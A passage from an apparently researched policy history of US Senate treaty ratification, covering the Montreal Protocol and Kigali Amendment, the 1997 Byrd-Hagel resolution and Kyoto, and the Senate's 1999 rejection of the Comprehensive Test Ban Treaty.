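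In the summer of 1986 two DuPont scientists modelled continued growth in CFC production and found significant ozone loss in nearly every scenario. One of them, Joe Steed, believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless industry acted first. In September the Alliance dropped its total opposition to controls, and DuPont followed. DuPont still saw "no immediate hazard" in current emissions, but it supported a protocol to limit them worldwide. It added that substitutes could be on the market in about five years if companies had the right incentives.

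Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont saw a commercial opportunity in those substitutes. The company expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs, with less competition and better margins. Customers would not pay that much while they could still buy CFCs, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. Since CFCs made up only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, manufacturers could afford to pay more for a substitute.

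This explains why DuPont could accept a treaty, but the company was reluctant to give up CFCs. It preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. In 1987 it told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to *Du Pont*, a campaign group's case study. The chronology *Additional Dates of Interest* records that three senators asked the company to stop making CFCs in February 1988 and that its chairman refused in March. DuPont supported the Protocol partly because the likely alternatives were stricter or applied only to American companies.

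Many of the companies that used CFCs were less willing. The Alliance estimated that even a freeze would cost the United States $1 billion between 1988 and 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. Sofaer and Negroponte acknowledged that some of these companies wanted weaker terms and that some environmental groups and senators wanted stronger ones, but they found general agreement that the country should ratify the Protocol as it stood.

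### The dispute inside the Reagan administration

In November 1986 the State Department authorised its negotiators to seek a freeze, followed by deep cuts. Early in 1987 officials elsewhere in the government began to question the science and the cost. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led the opposition, with support from the White House science office and parts of other departments. Paul Gigot, then a White House Fellow working for the Domestic Policy Council, warned that the administration might end up allied with Germany's Green Party, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan, Climate Hero* (2024).

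Most agencies accepted a freeze and a first cut of 20 per cent, but they disagreed about a further cut of 30 per cent. The State Department and the EPA wanted the further cut to take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voted to stop it. On 1 June 1987 Shultz wrote to Attorney General Edwin Meese, who chaired the council, that reopening the American position would damage the country's credibility and provoke a reaction in Congress. He proposed to take any remaining disagreement straight to the president, but Meese wanted to hear the other cabinet members first.

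Four days later, the Senate voted 80 to 2 to pass a resolution calling for a prompt, automatic cut of at least 50 per cent and the virtual elimination of the chemicals. The resolution did not bind Reagan, but it showed him that well over two-thirds of the Senate wanted a strong agreement. It also gave his negotiators a minimum target. The Protocol they brought back in September met the Senate's figure of 50 per cent, though it did not require elimination.

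Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, which had at first doubted the need for regulation, also came to support the cuts. It calculated that the freeze and the first 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits about 100 times the costs. A further 30 per cent cut would save another 78,700 lives. These figures look far too precise, since they rested on EPA projections of cancer deaths through 2165. Even so, the benefits of the first steps would have exceeded the costs unless they had been overstated about a hundredfold.

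Reagan met the council on 18 June and wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." Six days later he initialled his choices on a memorandum that listed each agency's position. Of the 11 agencies recorded on the second cut, six wanted it only if a majority of the parties voted for it, and three did not want to schedule it at all. Reagan sided with the other two, the State Department and the EPA, which wanted the cut to be automatic.

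Why he did so is still uncertain. Benedick later gave most of the credit to Shultz. The National Security Archive also points to the economists' analysis and the Iran-Contra scandal, which had weakened the administration's conservatives that month. The White House kept the decision quiet, and by September every interested agency had endorsed signing the Protocol. Republican senators therefore did not have to choose between their president and a cabinet department publicly opposing him.

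### From signature to ratification

The United States signed the Protocol on 16 September 1987. On 3 November, before Reagan had sent it to the Senate, senators introduced a resolution on ratifying it, according to GovInfo's *Ozone*, an index to the Congressional Record. Reagan transmitted the Protocol on 21 December. The Foreign Relations Committee reported it favourably and without reservation on 19 February 1988, according to the U.S. Senate's calendar. The Senate consented on 14 March, and Reagan signed the instrument of ratification on 5 April, less than seven months after the signing in Montreal.

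The State Department's report to the Senate described the costs as "relatively small", but this referred only to the American share of paying for a secretariat, meetings and expert panels, not to what companies and consumers would pay for substitutes. Senators had the economists' finding that the benefits were much larger than the costs of substitutes, and they faced the prospect that the EPA would impose similar costs anyway.

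More of the report dealt with trade. Within a year of the Protocol taking effect, its members would ban imports of the controlled chemicals from countries outside it. From the fourth year, the ban would extend to products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and members would also consider restricting goods made with them. A country that stayed out to sell cheap CFCs would lose its largest customers. These rules also protected American companies from competitors who had not accepted the cuts.

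The Protocol could not take effect until at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. The United States and the European Community each accounted for about 30 per cent, so without the Americans, almost every other consuming country would have had to join. In his message to the Senate, Reagan (1987) called American ratification "necessary" and argued that acting early would encourage others. Senators could also see that the Protocol would not bind the United States while most other large consumers stayed out.

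Despite support for the Protocol, Congress cut the EPA's budget for climate and ozone work by about 30 per cent, to $4 million, in December 1987, even as it gave the agency a stronger mandate on climate. The Senate had originally voted for $7 million, and the Climate Institute blamed the cut more on a chaotic budget process than on hostility.

### How much did the science decide?

Scientific consensus alone could explain the vote only if the evidence by March 1988 was strong enough to persuade people whatever their interests, and some of it was. In 1985 British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, much larger than anyone had predicted. An expedition that ended in October 1987, after the signing in Montreal, found that chlorine chemicals were the hole's main cause, and a scientific conference confirmed this in November. Six senators then asked the United Nations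 to call emergency meetings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987).

The evidence of ozone loss in the rest of the world was weaker. When Reagan made his decision in June 1987, most scientists expected significant ozone loss by 2040 unless governments acted, but they based this forecast on computer models. DuPont had pointed out in 1986 that measurements showed no persistent change in total global ozone over 20 years.

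The Ozone Trends Panel's announcement cannot explain the Senate's vote, because it came a day later, on 15 March 1988. The panel, a group of more than 100 scientists, reported that average ozone levels in the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by between 1.7 and 3 per cent since 1969, and by up to 6.2 per cent in winter. When Reagan ratified the Protocol in April, he referred to data that had appeared "only during the last few weeks" (Reagan Library, 1988).

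It did affect what DuPont and the EPA did next. Three weeks after refusing the senators' request, DuPont decided to stop making CFCs altogether, though it set no timetable at first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. On the day of ratification, the head of the EPA was already talking about further steps in response to "recent disturbing scientific evidence", according to EPA's *Lee M. Thomas Statement on U.S. Ratification of the Montreal Protocol* (1988). By September he was saying that countries had to go beyond the Protocol.

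People also drew different conclusions from the same evidence. In 1987 European producers still wanted limits that left room for growth, and Hodel's allies doubted that the science justified any further cuts. DuPont's scientists thought growth had to stop, and their company had more to gain from a worldwide limit.

Scientific evidence was still necessary. Without the 1974 theory that CFCs destroy ozone, the Clean Air Act would have had no ozone section, and without the Antarctic ozone hole, the issue might have stayed as quiet as it was in the early 1980s. But the act let the EPA regulate on a reasonable expectation of harm, so even uncertain science made regulation likely. The prospect of regulation led industry to support a treaty well before anyone had measured ozone loss over the United States.

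### The Kigali Amendment of 2022

Many of the same conditions held when the Senate voted on the Kigali Amendment, which governments adopted in 2016. The amendment limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone and had replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. It requires the United States and other developed countries to cut production and use of HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036.

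With the Kigali Amendment, Congress again legislated before the Senate voted. In 2020 Congress passed, and President Trump signed, the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which authorised a 15-year reduction in HFCs. The EPA issued rules in 2021 that met the amendment's requirements. When the Senate voted in September 2022, rejecting the amendment would not have stopped the reductions, according to Inside Climate News' *Senate Votes to Ratify the Kigali Amendment*.

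Business groups lobbied for consent. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged senators to vote yes and warned that it might count the vote in its annual ratings of them. The refrigeration industry had forecast in 2018 that the amendment would add 33,000 manufacturing jobs by 2027, raise exports by $5 billion and reduce imports by nearly $7 billion. These forecasts gave Republicans an economic case for a climate agreement, though the industry had every reason to make them generous.

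The Protocol's trade rules also helped. Industry groups warned that American companies would lose access to foreign markets if the country stayed out. The amendment's ban on trading HFCs with non-members begins in 2033, more than ten years after the Senate vote, although Inside Climate News gives the date as "after 2023".

The Senate also attached a condition about China, which has later deadlines because the Protocol treats it as a developing country. The resolution of ratification declared that China is not a developing country and directed the Secretary of State to propose that the parties stop treating it as one. Senators had raised a similar complaint about developing countries before Kyoto. Only the parties could change China's obligations, but the condition let senators support the amendment while objecting to how it treats China.

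Even with all this, Republicans opposed the amendment by 27 to 21. A law already in force, support from industry and a trade penalty secured the necessary two-thirds, but not another unanimous vote. The most likely reason is that the parties had divided over climate change since 1988. In late 1987, seven Republicans, including the conservative Steven Symms of Idaho, were among 19 senators who asked Reagan to raise the greenhouse effect with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. By 2022 the Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, had spent years mocking Democratic climate policies, although he voted for the amendment.

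## What did the 95–0 vote before Kyoto decide?

On 25 July 1997, the Senate voted 95–0 for a non-binding resolution telling President Clinton what it wanted from a climate agreement that governments planned to finish that December in Kyoto, Japan. The senators disagreed about what they were asking for, and some of them wanted a climate treaty, though people often describe the vote as a rejection of Kyoto. The Senate never voted on the Kyoto Protocol itself. Clinton signed it in 1998 but did not send it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

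### What the Senate had accepted in 1992

The Kyoto talks grew out of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which President George H. W. Bush signed in Rio de Janeiro on 12 June 1992. The Senate consented to it on 7 October, a month after receiving it. Within a week the United States became the first industrialised country to ratify, as Bush noted in *Statement on Signing the Instrument of Ratification* (1992).

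The Senate consented to the Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992 without a roll call. According to the Congressional Record's *Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992), Senator Wendell Ford of Kentucky asked for a division, in which senators stand to be counted, and the presiding officer announced that two-thirds had voted in favour. The Record gives no count or names. Every senator whose speech it prints supported the convention, so there was probably little opposition, but the Record cannot confirm accounts that the vote was unanimous. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Conditions Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) wrongly dates the Senate's consent to May 1992, when governments adopted the text.

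The convention was easy to support because it did not require any country to cut its emissions. Industrialised countries promised policies "with the aim of returning" their greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels and had to report their progress. Clayton Yeutter, who coordinated the White House position, wrote to a House committee chairman that the word "aim" was "carefully chosen" and was not a commitment. Republicans such as Mitch McConnell and Trent Lott praised Bush for keeping binding targets out. Al Gore, then a senator and Clinton's running mate, complained that the agreement was "completely devoid of any legally binding commitments to action", but he voted for it as a foundation for later limits. Even the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed regulating greenhouse gases, endorsed ratification, according to Climate Files' *1992 GCC UN Framework Convention on Climate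 Change Statement*.

Several senators were already anticipating a stronger agreement. McConnell argued that developing countries would not match American cuts, and that cuts by the United States alone would hold back its economy and do little for the climate. Larry Craig of Idaho used one of Gore's own calculations to argue against him. That April, Gore had told the Senate that even if every industrialised country halved its emissions, world emissions would still rise by 250 per cent by 2030 if developing countries continued on their current path.

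McConnell also obtained a public assurance from the Foreign Relations Committee's chairman, Claiborne Pell, who wanted binding limits. The committee stated in its report that any later decision to adopt "targets and timetables" for emissions would need the Senate's consent. A president who tried to reinterpret the convention as already containing them would also need consent, because this would alter the "shared understanding" on which the Senate had approved it. The Bush administration told the committee that it expected to submit any protocol containing targets and timetables to the Senate.

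The Senate did not make this understanding a condition in its resolution of ratification, but Ackerman (1998), in *Global Climate Change*, a legal analysis for Congress, doubted that any administration could ignore it. The understanding meant that a president who negotiated binding limits would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. It also affected how the United States later joined the Paris Agreement.

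### From a voluntary aim to binding limits

Within a few years it was clear that most industrialised countries would miss the voluntary aim. Senators said American emissions in 2000 were expected to be 10 to 13 per cent above it. In the spring of 1995 the convention's members met in Berlin and agreed to negotiate stronger commitments for industrialised countries. Under this decision, the Berlin Mandate, developing countries would take on no new commitments in that round. In July 1996 the State Department's Timothy Wirth announced that the United States wanted the new limits to be legally binding.

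The exemption for developing countries covered 129 countries, including China, India, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea. Its defenders argued that industrialised countries had caused most of the build-up of greenhouse gases and could better afford to act. The State Department wanted to bring developing countries in later and proposed to start discussing limits for them after Kyoto.

Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, introduced a resolution against this approach on 12 June 1997. His main partner was Chuck Hagel, a first-year Republican from Nebraska who chaired the subcommittee that held two hearings on it that month. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the resolution by voice vote on 17 July. The full Senate took it up eight days later, just before negotiators met again in Bonn.

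### What the resolution asked for

The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) has three main demands:

- *No new limits for industrialised countries alone.* The United States should not sign any agreement, at Kyoto or later, that set new limits for industrialised countries unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period". Those commitments could either "limit or reduce" emissions, so a developing country might have complied by slowing the growth of its emissions. A promise to negotiate later would not have been enough.
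- *No serious harm to the American economy.* The resolution gives no figure for serious harm and does not say who would judge it. Its preamble mentions job losses, trade disadvantages, and higher energy and consumer costs. A senator could have used this clause to oppose almost any limit on fossil fuels, or could have decided that a well-designed treaty met it.
- *A full account of laws and costs.* Any agreement that needed the Senate's consent should come with a detailed explanation of the laws and regulations required to carry it out, and an analysis of its costs.

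The first two demands concerned signing a treaty, which a president can do without the Senate. Clinton could meet only the third without help from other governments, but his administration had just abandoned an economic model of the treaty's effects. Hagel told the Senate that Janet Yellen, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, had called trying to assess those effects futile.

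### Why senators who disagreed could all vote yes

The resolution had 65 sponsors, 45 Republicans and 20 Democrats. The Senate allowed only two hours for debate, which the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) prints in full. Byrd suggested that all senators read the part beginning "Resolved", because he and Hagel agreed on that part. They agreed on little else, and John Kerry of Massachusetts, who managed the other half of the debate time, interpreted the text in a third way.

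| | Byrd | Hagel | Kerry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does climate change justify action now? | Yes | No, the science is unclear | Yes |
| What should developing countries accept? | Binding commitments from the start, suited to their level of industry | Legally binding commitments | Binding commitments by a fixed date, with more time for countries that need it |
| Should countries be able to trade emissions allowances? | Worth exploring | No | Yes, it is vital |
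| Does the resolution conflict with the Berlin Mandate? | Yes, deliberately | Yes | At first no, then partly |

Byrd believed that people were changing the climate and said he was not out to kill the treaty. He wanted China and other large emitters to make commitments at Kyoto, though these could be "relatively modest" at first. He promised to join in "the assassination of the treaty" if those countries were left out. Hagel thought there was no proven problem to solve and argued that the treaty under negotiation would fail both the developing-country test and the economic one.

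Kerry had worried about the phrase "same compliance period". After talks with Byrd's staff, he concluded that a country acting in good faith could take several years longer than others to reach its goal. He told the Senate that the resolution was about how to reduce greenhouse gases, "not whether", and that nothing in it was inconsistent with the Berlin Mandate. Byrd replied that it was inconsistent and that he had intended it to be. Kerry then corrected himself and said that the resolution did change the approach to including developing countries.

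Other supporters of a treaty also got Byrd to put a mild reading of the resolution on the record. Jeff Bingaman, a New Mexico Democrat, had declined to sponsor it because he feared it would demand the same commitments from the poorest countries as from the United States. Byrd answered that the resolution "should not be interpreted as a call for identical commitments". He told John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican, much the same. Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut went further, saying industrialised countries could start cutting first, as long as developing countries agreed to measurable reductions before the period ended.

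Opponents of a treaty read the clause more strictly. Lott, by then the majority leader, said that developing countries would have to "comply with the same regulations at the same time in the same treaty". Jon Kyl of Arizona noticed that colleagues were interpreting the clause differently and called it "somewhat unclear". He pointed out that developing countries could accept the same timetable with targets so lax that they changed nothing. James Inhofe of Oklahoma voted for the resolution but said he would oppose the treaty whatever happened.

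A yes vote did not commit any of these senators to supporting or opposing a particular treaty. Those who wanted a treaty could say, as Patty Murray of Washington did, that they were strengthening the American bargaining position, while opponents were setting conditions they expected Kyoto not to meet. Voting no would have meant defending an exemption for China to unions, farmers and manufacturers. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, estimated that the treaty would eliminate 1.25 to 1.5 million jobs, and eighteen farm and food organisations had written to Clinton in 1996 to oppose it.

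The argument about jobs was also about the climate, because if factories moved from the United States to countries without limits, Americans would lose work and emissions would not fall. Hagel quoted a draft study for the Energy Department which found that limits on six heavy industries would mainly move production and emissions to countries outside the agreement, assuming those countries had no limits. Kerry and others replied that trading emission allowances could keep costs down, as it had when American power companies cut sulphur dioxide. According to Max Baucus of Montana, that programme cost less than a tenth of what industry had predicted.

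Senators on both sides relied on a forecast that China would overtake the United States in emissions by 2015. China did so in about 2006, so the objection to leaving China out looks stronger now than it did then. The earlier date does not settle who should have paid for the cuts, and Byrd, Murray and Lieberman all accepted that richer countries should do more.

### Kyoto, a signature and a rejection

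In October 1997 Clinton proposed that industrialised countries return to 1990 emissions levels between 2008 and 2012. He added that the United States would not accept binding obligations unless key developing countries participated meaningfully. This condition was vaguer than the Senate's demand for specific, scheduled commitments.

The agreement negotiators reached in December was further from the Senate's terms. It required industrialised countries to cut their combined emissions to an average of at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. The United States had to cut its emissions by 7 per cent, the European Union by 8 per cent and Japan by 6 per cent. Clinton's negotiators won emissions trading and credit for projects that reduced emissions in developing countries. But the Protocol set no new limits for developing countries, so it failed the resolution's first test even on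 Kerry's or Lieberman's lenient reading.

Whether the Kyoto Protocol failed the Senate's economic test depended largely on emissions trading. In July 1998 the Council of Economic Advisers put the cost at $7 billion to $12 billion a year, assuming that Americans could buy many of their reductions cheaply abroad, including in developing countries. That October the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, estimated much higher costs for scenarios in which the country made most of the cuts at home.

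The United States signed the Protocol on 12 November 1998, during further talks in Buenos Aires. Gore, now vice president, said that the administration would not submit it to the Senate without meaningful participation by key developing countries. The administration had signed against the Senate's advice, but it followed that advice in holding the treaty back.

Ackerman had explained in April that a signature would express political approval and create at least a moral obligation to seek ratification. The United States would also have to avoid acts that defeated the treaty's purpose until it made clear that it did not intend to join. A signature would not let Clinton impose emissions limits at home, and Ackerman found no clear legal basis for applying the Protocol provisionally while the Senate waited. Congress made sure of this by adding terms to spending laws that barred the Environmental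 Protection Agency from using the money to carry out the Protocol before ratification. According to the Congressional Research Service (2000), in April 2000 the administration was still trying to make Kyoto acceptable to Congress.

George W. Bush ended the attempt two months after taking office. In a letter of 13 March 2001 to Hagel and three other Republican senators, he opposed the Protocol because it exempted 80 per cent of the world and would cause "serious harm to the U.S. economy". His reasons closely followed the resolution's first two demands, and he cited the 95–0 vote as proof of a consensus against Kyoto. The Protocol took effect without the United States in 2005. It needed ratification by industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36 per cent, so the others could reach the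 threshold only with Russia.

### Did the resolution kill Kyoto?

The 95–0 resolution was non-binding, so it could not have stopped senators from voting for the Protocol or Clinton from asking them to. There is still a case that the vote settled the matter five months before Kyoto. Gore made participation by developing countries a condition of submitting the treaty, and Bush cited the vote count when he rejected it. Any of the 95 senators who later supported Kyoto would also have had to explain why its exemptions no longer mattered, though Kerry, Lieberman and Bingaman had already prepared such explanations during the debate.

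Clinton's main difficulty was winning enough Republican votes. The Senate had 55 Republicans and 45 Democrats, so he needed at least 22 Republicans to reach 67 votes, even if he kept every Democrat. Only ten Republicans had not sponsored the resolution. If the 45 Republican sponsors had held to its terms, Kyoto could not have won more than 55 votes, and 20 of the Democrats were sponsors too. McConnell and Craig had already raised the resolution's objections in 1992, before anyone had drafted a binding target.

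This makes it very likely that the Kyoto Protocol would have failed even without the 1997 vote, but it does not show that every binding climate treaty would have. Some of the 45 Republicans might have accepted one that included China, though Inhofe certainly would not have. The 95–0 count does not show how many senators agreed with him, because those who opposed any binding climate treaty and those who only wanted a different one could both vote for the resolution.

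That uncertainty is the basis for a more critical view of the negotiators, that they ignored usable advice from the Senate. Byrd was willing to let developing countries start with modest limits, and he was open to trading and joint projects that would reward them for taking part. Frank Murkowski of Alaska, who chaired the energy committee, suggested that if developing countries could not be brought in by December, Kyoto might at least produce a "roadmap" towards commitments by all countries. According to Baucus, Wirth himself had told a Senate committee that Byrd's position was "largely on the button".

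However, the United States had agreed in Berlin to exempt developing countries from new commitments, and those countries had no reason to give up the exemption. At Kyoto they rejected New Zealand's proposal that they accept binding limits later. Delegates even dropped a draft article that would have let developing countries take on limits voluntarily, after China, India and others objected. American negotiators probably could not have met the Senate's first demand in the five months they had. The Senate's advice would have been much more useful before Berlin, when the exemption was still negotiable.

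They could still have refused to accept a 7 per cent cut that had almost no chance in the Senate. Jon Hovi, Detlef Sprinz and Guri Bang examined why they did not in *Why the United States did not become a party to the Kyoto Protocol* (2012). Theories of international bargaining usually assume that negotiators seek agreements that their legislatures will approve. To find out why this had not happened, the three researchers asked 26 American, German and Norwegian participants and observers about three possible explanations:

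- The delegations at Kyoto thought that the Senate was bluffing.
- European governments preferred a more ambitious agreement without the United States to a weaker one that included it.
- Clinton and Gore had given up on the Senate and wanted an agreement that would make them look committed to the climate.

Each explanation had some support, but the interviewees found the one about Clinton and Gore the most convincing. That explanation fits the administration's decision to accept a deeper cut than it had proposed without getting the commitments from developing countries it had called essential. If it is right, the resolution may have had an effect Byrd did not intend. Once Clinton and Gore believed they could not get 67 votes, they had less reason to bargain for terms senators might accept.

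The interviews are weaker evidence about motives than about reputations, because the people interviewed were looking back on a failure that many of them had taken part in. Clinton and Gore may also have hoped that developing countries would accept limits later and that a future Senate would be more favourable. At the Buenos Aires talks in 1998, Argentina and Kazakhstan offered to take on limits voluntarily, but China and India, the countries senators had mentioned most often, did not.

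## Why did the Senate reject the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999?

By mid-September 1999, enough senators had privately agreed to vote against the CTBT to defeat it. The Senate had held no hearings devoted to the treaty, and the Democrats demanding a vote did not know how many opponents they faced. On 13 October, 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 against, short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Supporters have blamed party politics and a rushed debate ever since, while the senators who organised the defeat maintain that they beat a bad treaty on its merits.

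### What the treaty bans

The CTBT bans the underground tests that the 1963 treaty had allowed. It prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", with no minimum size and no end date. The five long-established nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) take this to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Laboratories may still simulate explosions on computers and run "subcritical" experiments, which produce no such reaction.

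The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world. Once it is in force, a member can also ask for an on-site inspection of a suspicious event, which Khrushchev had refused to allow in 1963. A member can withdraw if its supreme national interests require it. Members cannot attach reservations, so the Senate could not limit the ban to ten years or allow the United States to carry out very small tests.

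According to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), negotiators in Geneva failed to reach the unanimity their rules required. Governments therefore took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 to 3. On 24 September 1996 Clinton became the first leader to sign it, with the pen Kennedy had used to sign the 1963 treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty takes effect only when 44 listed countries, including the United States, have all ratified it.

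### Could a country hide a small test?

Both sides accepted that a small enough explosion could escape detection, but disagreed about how much that mattered. *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control* (Owens, 1999) presents the opponents' argument that monitors cannot reliably distinguish a very small nuclear explosion from an earthquake or a conventional blast. It adds that a country could muffle a larger nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, a technique called *decoupling*. The CIA had said it might miss small tests. Defense Secretary William Cohen, who was campaigning for the treaty, admitted that the United States would not catch every test a country tried to conceal.

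Paul Robinson, the director of the Sandia weapons laboratory, testified to senators that explosions below a kiloton could be useful for certain weapon designs, and that monitors were very unlikely ever to become sensitive enough to identify every such explosion.

Cohen and General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that tests small enough to escape detection had no military significance. Daryl Kimball, who ran a coalition campaigning for the treaty, explains in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* that a test of less than a few hundred tons cannot show whether both stages of a modern hydrogen bomb work. In 1995 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on defence, had also found that the smallest tests would teach a country little about building a new weapon. If so, a country that cheated would risk getting caught and gain little.

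In 2002, a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that monitors could detect explosions of about 100 tons in hard rock across Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America, and that no country could be confident of hiding one larger than a kiloton or two. Detection was therefore better than the opponents had feared, but this does not fully answer Robinson, because by Kimball's own figures a well-concealed test of several hundred tons might teach a country something useful.

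Opponents also doubted that anyone would punish a cheater who was caught, a problem that better seismographs could not have solved. Owens notes that the Clinton administration had not imposed sanctions on China for sending missiles to Pakistan, and argues that governments with a stake in an agreement tend to explain violations away.

### Could the laboratories vouch for warheads without testing them?

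The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, when Congress imposed a moratorium that Clinton later extended. The laboratories relied instead on *stockpile stewardship*, a programme that cost $4.5 billion a year. Each year technicians took apart a sample of warheads, looked for deterioration and replaced or remade the faulty parts. Scientists also developed computer models to predict how ageing weapons would perform.

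James Schlesinger, who had run the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission, was the most influential critic. On 6 October 1999 he told the Armed Services Committee that without underground tests, confidence in the arsenal would inevitably decline. During the Cold War the laboratories had prevented warheads from getting too old by replacing them with new, tested designs. By 1999 the average warhead was 14 years old, and most were designed to last 20. Schlesinger also pointed out that the stockpile stewardship program would not be fully operational for another ten years, and he particularly disliked that the ban would be permanent.

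Lott and Kyl, two of the treaty's main Republican opponents, relied on a 1987 report from the Livermore weapons laboratory. It found that a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to fix problems, and that in three-quarters of those cases only continued testing had revealed the problem. Kimball responds by citing a 1996 study by all three weapons laboratories. It found that nuclear tests had uncovered fewer than 1 per cent of the about 830 defects identified between 1958 and 1993, and that only one of the 387 tests since 1970 had revealed a flaw caused by age.

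These figures count different things, so they don't contradict each other. The Livermore report counts designs with a serious problem of any kind, including some that had never worked properly. The later study counts individual defects, most of which inspectors found by taking warheads apart. Testing had clearly mattered for new designs, especially early ones, but it had been a poor way to detect ageing in proven ones. Since the United States was keeping old designs and building no new ones, the later study was more relevant to the treaty. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons, told senators that parts remade to the original specifications would be "as good as the day they were first made".

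The directors of the three laboratories made statements that both sides could quote. On 7 October they testified that the country was entering "uncharted waters" and that stewardship might not succeed. When Senator Carl Levin pressed them, they said they supported the treaty if Congress fully funded the programme and the Senate adopted Clinton's safeguards. In a joint letter the next day, they wrote that they were "confident" of maintaining the deterrent without tests, though they could not guarantee it indefinitely. Kimball suspects that they emphasised the difficulties partly to protect their budgets.

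Clinton had announced six safeguards in 1995. Four resembled those of 1963, except that stewardship replaced underground tests. The fifth was better intelligence on other countries' weapons. Under the last, Safeguard F, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if the secretaries of defense and energy could no longer certify a critical type of warhead. Shelton and four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs supported the treaty, and Shelton testified that the country should join it with these safeguards. But while Kennedy had been able to promise doubters continued testing, Clinton could offer them only the stewardship programme they doubted and the option of withdrawing from the treaty if it failed.

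Outside scientists have mostly sided with the treaty's supporters on this question. In 1995 JASON judged that the arsenal was safe and reliable and that the United States could accept a permanent ban. An Energy Department review in December 1999 found that stewardship was working, though the department was judging its own programme. National Academy panels in 2002 and 2012 concluded that the country could keep its warheads safe and reliable without nuclear explosions as long as it paid for the work. Schlesinger was right that nobody could prove this in 1999.

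### Helms's hold and Kyl's count

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms of North Carolina, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to him the following January that he would hold no hearings on it until the committee had received the Kyoto Protocol and a set of changes to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Clinton would not submit Kyoto without commitments from developing countries, and he was waiting for Russia's parliament to ratify START II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, before sending the ABM changes. Helms could therefore expect a long wait, and the 45 Democrats lacked the majority needed to take the treaty away from his committee.

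The treaty's opponents began to organise in the spring of 1999. Jon Kyl of Arizona learned in April that the administration was arranging an international conference on the treaty for that autumn. He expected Clinton to use it to campaign for ratification, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Right Thing for Our Country*, which gives the opponents' side of the story. Kyl recruited Paul Coverdell of Georgia, and in May the two began asking Republican colleagues how they would vote.

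During the August recess they prepared briefing books, and in September they brought in experts to talk to senators. Schlesinger addressed a lunch for Republicans on 21 September and later spent half an hour with Susan Collins of Maine, who had been wavering. Lott, the majority leader, said that nobody had influenced him more. The count of committed opponents rose quickly:

| Date in 1999 | Committed to vote no | Most votes the treaty could still win |
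|---|---|---|
| June | About 30 | About 70 |
| 14 September | 34 | 66 |
| End of September | 44 | 56 |

With all 100 senators voting, the treaty needed 67 votes, so 34 opponents could defeat it. Lott and Helms decided to wait until they had 40 before allowing a vote, because Helms remembered senators giving way to White House pressure over the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997.

On 20 July all 45 Senate Democrats signed a letter asking for hearings on the treaty, and two Republicans, Arlen Specter and Jim Jeffords, sent one of their own. On 8 September Byron Dorgan of North Dakota threatened to obstruct the Senate's business until Lott brought the treaty to the floor. Two days later Lott warned that if the Senate took it up without proper consideration, "it could be defeated".

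According to Kimball's *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification* (1999), supporters thought they needed about 15 of the 20 to 25 senators they regarded as undecided. That implies they counted only 23 to 28 firm opponents, when Kyl already had 34. On 22 September Clinton's national security adviser, Sandy Berger, met the Senate's Democratic leaders to plan a non-binding resolution calling for a vote by the end of the following March. They discussed whether Lott might respond with a quick vote, and thought it unlikely.

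### The agreement of 1 October

On 29 September, Joseph Biden of Delaware told Helms about the planned resolution. Lott said the resolution was unnecessary and offered ten hours of debate and a vote by 7 October. The Democrats bargained for more time. On 1 October the Senate adopted a unanimous consent agreement, which any senator could have blocked, for a vote as early as 12 October. Under the agreement, the treaty would bypass the Foreign Relations Committee, and each party's leader could offer one amendment to the resolution of ratification.

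The Democrats had reasons to accept a vote in 1999. Without one, the Senate would probably not take up the treaty until 2001, after the next presidential election, and they thought leaving it in committee might do as much damage as defeat. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, also expected to find Republicans who would help write acceptable conditions, as some had done for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Biden was more fatalistic, saying that if the treaty was going to die, he wanted the world to know who had killed it.

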